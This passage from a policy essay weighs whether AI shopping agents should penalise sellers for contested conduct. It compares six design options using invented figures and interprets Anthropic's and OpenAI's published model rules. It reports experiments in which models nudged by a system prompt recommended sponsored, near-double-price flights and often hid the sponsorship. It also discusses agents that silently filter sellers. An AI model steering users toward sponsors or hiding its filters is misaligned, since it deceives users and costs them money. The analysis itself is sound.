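Under these rules, critics of Firm A and critics of Firm B can both act on their objection to a policy, but they cannot extend it to everyone who shares the owner's faith or race.

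The instruction "Give preference to Black-owned shops" is harder. A $5 bonus for these shops produces the same ranking as a $5 penalty for all the others. If the agent should refuse to penalise shops because of the owner's race, it isn't obvious why it may reward them on that basis.

Supporters of the preference for Black-owned shops can argue that it takes less from any one shop than avoiding Black-owned shops does. Suppose a town has 100 similar shops, five of them Black-owned, and a group of users spends $1,000 at each. If they avoid the five, each of those shops loses $1,000. If they instead move the same total of $5,000 to the five, each of the other 95 loses about $53. Supporters will add that buying from Black-owned shops doesn't express contempt for anybody else. Critics will answer, as they do about Firm B, that an owner's race should never count.

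That question is contested, so a developer following its own policy would let users set the preference. But a user might then ask the agent to prefer white-owned shops. If the other 95 shops in the town all have white owners, this amounts to avoiding the five. A developer that allows the first preference but refuses this one relies on the size and history of the groups, and some informed people reject that reasoning. If it allows both, it helps users exclude a minority, and if it refuses both, it sides with those who think race should never count. In each case, the developer takes a position on a question much like the one Firm B raises.

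The agent would also need to know who owns each shop. Some owners advertise that their business is Black-owned, but an agent that guessed owners' religion from their surnames would often be wrong. In the EU, Article 9 also protects individual shop owners, so a developer that compiled its own list of Jewish-owned businesses could break the law before anyone used it.

### Does commercial influence fill the gap?

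Defenders of moral defaults sometimes argue that whoever pays the developer will decide what an agent without moral rules recommends, so the agent won't simply look for the best offer. Developers do have a financial incentive to allow this. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that they reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Bartholomew notes that the software company Salesforce promotes AI agents that can "effortlessly upsell".

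The best evidence on how models respond comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, a business's instructions to the model, encouraged the assistant to favour a few sponsoring airlines but did not order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

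On average across different kinds of user, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models were more likely to recommend it to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored flight 88% of the time. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in an average of 65% of cases.

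Maier and colleagues repeated the first experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, so the problem isn't limited to the original 23 models. But the rate depended on details of the method. GPT-4o picked the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the original results implied about 71%. Asking first for a neutral table comparing the flights may be a simple defence. When users did this, the rate fell to 1% for the ten models and to zero for the two OpenAI models.

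These experiments show that one mild sentence from the business running an agent can override a price-and-quality default and lead the agent to recommend a much worse deal. The experiments don't show that leaving out a moral rule causes this. The models favoured the sponsors because the prompt encouraged them to, and neither study compared agents with and without a rule about sellers' conduct.

Adding such a rule wouldn't keep sponsors out either. Let s be the boost a seller gets for paying the developer:

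score = value on price, quality and fit − m × d + s

The formula doesn't reduce s when m grows. Suppose three photographers charge $2,000, $2,200 and $2,400, and the most expensive pays for a boost worth $500. The agent books him under a price-and-quality default, and still books him if the developer adds a $300 penalty for Firm A, because his boost puts him ahead of both the others. To stop this, the developer has to set s to zero, which it can do with or without a moral default.

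Sponsors could also pay to influence which moral rules users choose. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility of a model slanting its political answers towards whichever party had paid the company. Similarly, a campaign group could pay a developer to put its cause at the top of the settings menu, or to word the question about Firm A so that most users give the answer the group wants.

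## Options between one moral default and no default

A developer may be reluctant either to sanction Firm A on everyone's behalf or to leave the choice to a setting that few users ever open. Several designs lie between these options, and they differ mainly in what the agent does when a user has stated no preference.

This section compares the options using the invented figures from earlier sections. Firm A, the photographer, loses 18% of its sales under a moral default and 1.2% if users have to act for themselves. It breaks even at a loss of 12.5%. The developer's agents make 20% of the firm's bookings. Of the developer's users, 30% condemn the policy, but only 6% would avoid the firm without prompting. Each design below needs further invented assumptions.

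### Six designs

#### Show the fact and let the user decide

The agent ranks photographers on price and quality. If Firm A comes first, the agent shows the couple a note before it pays: "This photographer doesn't take same-sex weddings." If they ignore the note, they get Firm A. The note takes less of their time than a question would because it needs no answer, but it is also easier to miss.

The couple make the moral judgement, but the developer has decided which facts are worth mentioning. An agent that mentions Firm A's policy but never Firm B's grants for Black founders implies that only Firm A's conduct needs justifying.

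Suppose the line persuades half of the users who condemn the policy but wouldn't have acted on their own. This half makes up 12% of all users. Together with the 6% who would have acted anyway, they reduce Firm A's sales by 3.6%. Some people treat any notice as a warning, so the line may also put off users who don't condemn the policy. If it puts off a tenth of them, the loss rises to 5%.

The line can affect the agent too. Buecheler and colleagues found that adding one sentence could change an agent's choice between matched products, so the developer should have the agent finish its ranking before it looks up the policy. If the agent buys while the couple are asleep, they won't see the line until they read the receipt, and by then it helps only if the photographer allows cancellations. Photographers who turn couples away without announcing it get no line.

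#### Ask once at set-up

A new user sees a short list of policies and says whether the agent should avoid sellers that have them. The agent follows her judgement, or buys on price and quality if she presses "skip".

If half of the users who condemn the policy but wouldn't have acted on their own answer the question, and half of those choose to avoid such firms, that adds 6% of users to the 6% who would have acted anyway. Firm A then loses 2.4% of its sales.

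This design asks the question too early. A man who installs an agent to reorder printer paper isn't thinking about photographers and sees no prices. When he plans his wedding five years later, he may have forgotten that he ever answered. The agent would learn more if it asked how much extra he would pay to avoid a firm. If all the users who want to avoid Firm A said $125, a penalty of that size would divert three of the ten bookings in the earlier example, and the firm's loss would fall from 2.4% to 0.7%.

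The agent must also decide which later purchases a user's earlier answer covers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking.

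The cupcake case is easy because the purpose of the instruction is obvious, but with Firm A it often isn't. A woman who wants no part in the policy at her own wedding might not mind the same photographer taking her passport picture, but a woman who wants to deny him income would. If the set-up question doesn't ask for the reason, the agent has to guess.

#### Offer rule sets from outside groups

Churches, gay-rights groups and consumer organisations could publish rules about which firms to avoid, and users could subscribe to them, much as people subscribe to lists that tell an ad blocker what to hide. If a user says nothing, she has no list, and her agent books on price and quality. If she subscribes, she decides to trust the group, and the group judges Firm A.

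This design has an advantage over a bare setting because a group can employ people to check photographers' policies, which hardly any couple would do, and groups that disagree can publish opposing lists.

But a list bundles many judgements. Suppose 4% of users condemn Firm A's policy but act on that view only because a list makes it easy. Another 5% don't think Firm A does wrong but subscribe for other reasons, such as the list's rules on child labour. Together with the 6% who would have acted anyway, these users cost the firm 3% of its sales. A third of that loss comes from the users who don't think the firm does wrong.

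The developer still chooses which groups to admit. It could require each group to publish its reasons, date its entries and respond to firms that say they have changed. It also has to avoid preselecting a list for users who skip the question, because that would be a moral default under another organisation's name. A single list could also gain too much influence. If one group's list were equally popular with every developer's users, Firm A's loss would double to 6%, and the group would hold some of the power that worried the developer's critics.

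#### Vary the default with public opinion

Under this design, the agents of silent users are divided in the same proportion as those users' opinions. In the example, 84% of users are silent, meaning they neither set the sanction themselves nor switch it off. Silent users who condemn the policy make up 24% of all users, or 29% of the silent ones. The developer therefore picks 29% of the silent users at random, and their agents avoid Firm A. The other silent users' agents book on price and quality.

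Firm A loses 6% of its sales, the same as if everyone who condemns the policy, and no one else, refused to book. Because the draws are independent, the loss is also predictable.

For users the design works badly, because a random draw doesn't pick out the people who object. About 17% of all users condemn the policy and get an agent that books Firm A, while another 17% see nothing wrong with the policy and get an agent that avoids it. In all, 34% of users have an agent that acts against their view. Under a price-and-quality default the figure is 24%, so following the majority makes fewer mistakes than copying the split. (Under a moral default it is 60%.)

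The public makes the moral judgement here, but the developer chooses how to measure it. Suppose the developer used one of PRRI's national figures for 2024 instead of its own users' views. Firm A's future would then depend on which survey question the developer picked. If the developer used the 58% who opposed religious refusals, Firm A would lose 10.9% of its sales and survive. If the developer used the 75% who favoured anti-discrimination laws, Firm A would lose 13.8% and make a loss.

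#### Down-rank with a cap on the total effect

The developer could keep a moral default and limit the damage. When a user says nothing about the moral issue, the agent ranks the photographers with and without a penalty. If the penalty changes the winner, the agent adds one to a shared tally. Once the tally reaches the year's limit, every agent drops the penalty.

Firm A photographs 50 weddings a year. The developer's agents book ten of them, including an average of 8.4 for silent users. A $175 penalty diverts 40% of the silent users' bookings, or about 3.4. If the developer caps diversions at two, Firm A loses those two plus another 0.6 from users who would have avoided it anyway. The total is 2.6 weddings, or 5.2% of its sales.

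With a cap, the developer still judges the firm and spends the money of users who disagree, but the firm loses less. In the earlier example, an 18% loss of sales cost Firm B $720,000 a year, on top of the $200,000 it spends on its grants. The owner would keep the programme only if it were worth at least $920,000 a year to them. A 4% cap would limit the cost of lost sales to $160,000 a year and lower that threshold to $360,000.

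Critics of a firm will ask what purpose a sanction serves if the firm can afford to ignore it. Their complaint is fair, because a cap low enough to let Firm A keep its policy leaves the couples it turns away no better off.

The cap also has practical problems. If the tally reaches two in March, the rule raises prices for couples who book in February but not for those who book in April. The developer also has to estimate each firm's total sales, most of which it never sees. A cap set by one developer doesn't bind the others, and if they adopt the same cap separately, Firm A could lose 10.4%. The developers could keep a joint tally, but pooling sales data with rivals may create problems under competition law.

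#### Sanction only what law or broad agreement settles

A developer could sanction firms only for conduct that a court has ruled unlawful or that nearly everyone condemns. Firm A's policy is contested under the test proposed earlier, so agents whose users have said nothing about it would still book the firm, which would lose only the 1.2% of sales from users who act for themselves. Courts and the public make the moral judgement, although the developer still decides when they have settled a question. The design fails when the consensus is wrong, and it gives odd results where the law varies by place. Only about half of US states ban refusals like Firm A's, so if the developer treated such a law as settling the question, a photographer could lose 18% of sales on one side of a state line and 1.2% on the other.

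### The designs compared

| Design | A silent user's agent | Who judges Firm A | Sales Firm A loses | Loss if every developer does the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral default | Avoids Firm A | Developer | 18% | 36% |
| Public-opinion default | Avoids Firm A in 29% of cases | Public, through a poll | 6% | 12% |
| Capped down-ranking | Penalises Firm A until the cap | Developer | 5.2% | 10.4% |
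| Showing the fact | Books Firm A with a notice | User | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Outside rule sets | Books Firm A | Outside group and subscriber | 3% | 6% |
| Asking at set-up | Books Firm A | User | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Settled wrongs only | Books Firm A | Courts and public | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| User choice | Books Firm A | User | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The order of the middle rows depends on guesses. For instance, if the notice persuaded everyone who condemns the policy, showing the fact would cost Firm A as much as the public-opinion default does.

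A sturdier result is that Firm A can lose at most 6% of its sales through one developer, or 12% through all of them, as long as only people who condemn the policy avoid the firm. This is because 30% of users condemn the policy and the developer's agents make 20% of the firm's sales. In both cases, the firm remains at least slightly profitable. A design can push it into a loss only by also withholding purchases from people who see nothing wrong with the policy. This would change if more users condemned the policy or if agents made a larger share of bookings.

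### What developers' published rules imply

Two leading developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced Anthropic's current framework for Claude in January. OpenAI replaced its August Model Spec with the newest version on 29 October 2026.

The chapters on helpfulness and ethics in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contain no rule about penalising sellers for their conduct. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists no such rule among the October changes to the Model Spec, though the Spec is long and one of its worked examples may come closer. Anthropic also uses some narrower guidelines in training that it doesn't publish widely, so a rule about sellers could exist that outsiders haven't seen. What these documents imply for Firm A therefore has to be inferred from more general principles.

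#### Anthropic's constitution

The clearest implication is that an agent shouldn't hide its filters. Claude may decline part of a task, and it needn't always explain why, but it should be open about not helping and shouldn't pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. An agent that silently drops Firm A and presents the $2,200 photographer as the cheapest one available is passing off a worse answer, which it could avoid by telling the couple it has left out a cheaper photographer.

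Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone tells it to do. In its example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments is more to blame if he does it unasked than if the client told him to. By this reasoning, a developer needs a better justification for a sanction that the couple never requested than for the same sanction when a user requests it. Although the couple didn't ask for Firm A by name either, as a critic of the firm could point out, booking it at least meets their request for a photographer within their budget.

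The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair on political and social topics. It asks Claude to use neutral terms and not to volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. These rules cover what Claude says, but it would be strange if Claude couldn't volunteer an opinion on same-sex weddings and could still move a $2,000 booking because of that opinion.

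The constitution suggests judging a response as a policy by imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. If 1,000 couples ask for a photographer and the invented figures hold, 300 condemn Firm A's policy and 60 would avoid the firm without prompting. Silently dropping the firm would suit some of the 300 and mislead the other 700. Booking it without mentioning its policy would disappoint at least the 60. Mentioning the policy adds a sentence most couples don't need, but it lets all of them act on their own view.

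Anthropic also warns that because Claude works at such a scale, its errors can repeat across many conversations and be harder to correct. It therefore prefers Claude to raise a concern or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own judgement.

Supporters of a moral default can also cite the constitution. It includes the equal and fair treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh, and it doesn't rank them against political freedom or personal autonomy. Businesses can switch off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. An openly religious or progressive shopping app could probably give Claude its own moral rule, as long as it stayed within Anthropic's usage policies.

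#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the new version around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The October update left the ranking of instructions beneath these values mostly intact. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can override weaker defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override stronger ones, including objectivity, so that they don't drift unnoticed.

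This distinction matters for an agent that knows its user. In an example Clubic reports, users who have told ChatGPT they are committed Democrats and ask about a Supreme Court decision should still get both sides' arguments, unless they have asked for a partisan view. Infobae describes another example, in which the model compares job offers. It may consider that the user once said she wanted predictable hours, if it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it.

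Three couples show where the line would fall:

- One couple told the agent last year that they won't hire photographers who turn away same-sex couples. It can act on that, and should say that it is doing so.
- One couple mentioned voting Democrat. The agent shouldn't infer a boycott from their politics.
- One couple said nothing relevant. The agent has no grounds for a sanction.

The Spec's rule on objectivity covers answers, so applying it to purchases extends it. But OpenAI's earlier announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, gives the broader aim as "avoiding steering users with an agenda", and a moral default steers how a couple spends its money.

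OpenAI also wrote in March that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it doesn't want to do. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without insisting that he first justify the business on ethical grounds. A couple who ask for Firm A by name would presumably get the same treatment. The silent couple are a harder case, because the argument is about obeying instructions and they have given none on this point.

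One of the Spec's firmest commitments is ambiguous here. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Firm A could argue that a rule applied by millions of agents is exclusion on a very large scale, while its critics could argue that the photographer is the one excluding people. The phrase appears in a list with manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, which suggests that OpenAI had more serious harms in mind than lost wedding bookings.

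OpenAI has committed that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, adapting the model to a place will not override any principle stronger than a weak default, except to comply with the law. If objectivity covers the choice of sellers, the public-opinion design would conflict with this commitment, because ChatGPT couldn't avoid Firm A in one country and book it in another merely because public opinion differs. The commentator thezvi found that the spec's October 2026 version left this commitment unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

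Spending limits give users only partial protection against a moral default, because the default can raise the price they pay without exceeding the limit. Clubic describes a business trip to London for which the agent proposes a $4,000 ceiling and a 24-hour deadline, and may not exceed either, even to the user's benefit. A moral default that moves the couple from the $2,000 photographer to the $2,200 one stays within their $2,500 limit.

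OpenAI gives companies that build apps on its models wide freedom because it trusts that apps which restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That works only if users can see the restriction, and a hidden filter keeps them from seeing it.

#### From documents to behaviour

The two companies' rules seem to favour booking on price and quality when the user states no moral preference, mentioning a seller's policy when the user would want to know, and following explicit instructions to avoid a firm. They weigh heavily against filtering out sellers without telling the user. They leave more room for the agent to refuse openly, particularly in Anthropic's case, because the constitution lets Claude decline as a "transparent conscientious objector".

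Both documents describe aims that the models don't always meet. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's think tank, told a Harvard audience in September that he couldn't promise Claude would always follow the constitution. OpenAI made a similar admission about its current models and the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

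The two approaches may also fail differently. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to writing strict rules, whereas thezvi sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action. If an agent relying on judgement is wrong about Firm A, there may be no specific sentence that critics can ask the AI's developer to delete.

### From a house view to clients' instructions

Other businesses that act for clients have faced the same choice between a house view and the client's own instructions. One gave up its house view voluntarily, and a regulator restricted another's.

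#### Glass Lewis

Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how large investors should vote at companies' annual meetings. For years it published recommendations under a single benchmark policy, which clients without their own policy could follow. In October 2025 it announced that it would end the benchmark in 2027, after which clients would vote by their own policies or choose from several standard viewpoints.

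Company executives and Republican politicians had long complained that a couple of advisers swayed too many votes, especially on social and environmental proposals. Glass Lewis attributed the change to the widening differences between its clients.

The new arrangement resembles the design with outside rule sets, and some of the same objections apply. Glass Lewis will still write the options investors choose from. Small investors may lack the staff to choose well, and companies will no longer have one published standard to prepare for.

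Ending one house view can also lead to another. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and began using an in-house AI tool instead. That may suit its clients, but it replaces the advisers' judgement with the fund manager's, and the savers whose money it invests still haven't chosen whose judgement to follow.

The comparison with purchasing agents is loose. Glass Lewis's clients are mostly professional investors with a duty to think about their votes, and the firm can ask each of them to pick a policy before 2027. A developer with millions of users will always have many who don't pick one. A benchmark recommendation also leaves the final vote to the client, whereas a purchasing agent may pay the photographer before the couple have reviewed the choice.

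#### The order on Omnicom and IPG

Advertising agencies decide where much of their clients' advertising money goes. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the agency group Omnicom to buy its rival IPG on the condition that the merged company not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients can still tell Omnicom to keep their ads off websites whose politics they dislike, but Omnicom can't make that choice for all its clients.

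That is close to the argument from the buyer's judgement. The order lets clients boycott but stops the intermediary from boycotting on behalf of clients who never asked it to. Under the same principle, a purchasing agent could follow a user's instruction to avoid Firm A but could not apply a moral default. The photographer's loss would then be 1.2%, the figure under user choice.

Critics of the order argued that the Commission was using a merger review to protect conservative publishers, and that an advertising agency's advice about where to advertise is protected speech. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued the Commission in February 2026, arguing that the order in effect stopped Omnicom from using its ratings and violated the First Amendment. The critics' objection also applies to any law against moral defaults, because the government would have to decide which of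 a purchasing agent's reasons for avoiding a seller are political and which are about quality.

The order is also a weak legal precedent because it is a settlement that binds one company and it came out of competition law. The Commission worried that a few large agencies might coordinate their refusals, which a single developer writing its own rule does not do. Several developers agreeing on a shared list of photographers to avoid would look much more like what the order was meant to prevent.

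The Omnicom rule also protects publishers' viewpoints. The judges in 303 Creative disagreed about whether a refusal like Firm A's is speech or conduct, and a regulator would have to answer that question before extending the rule to purchasing agents.
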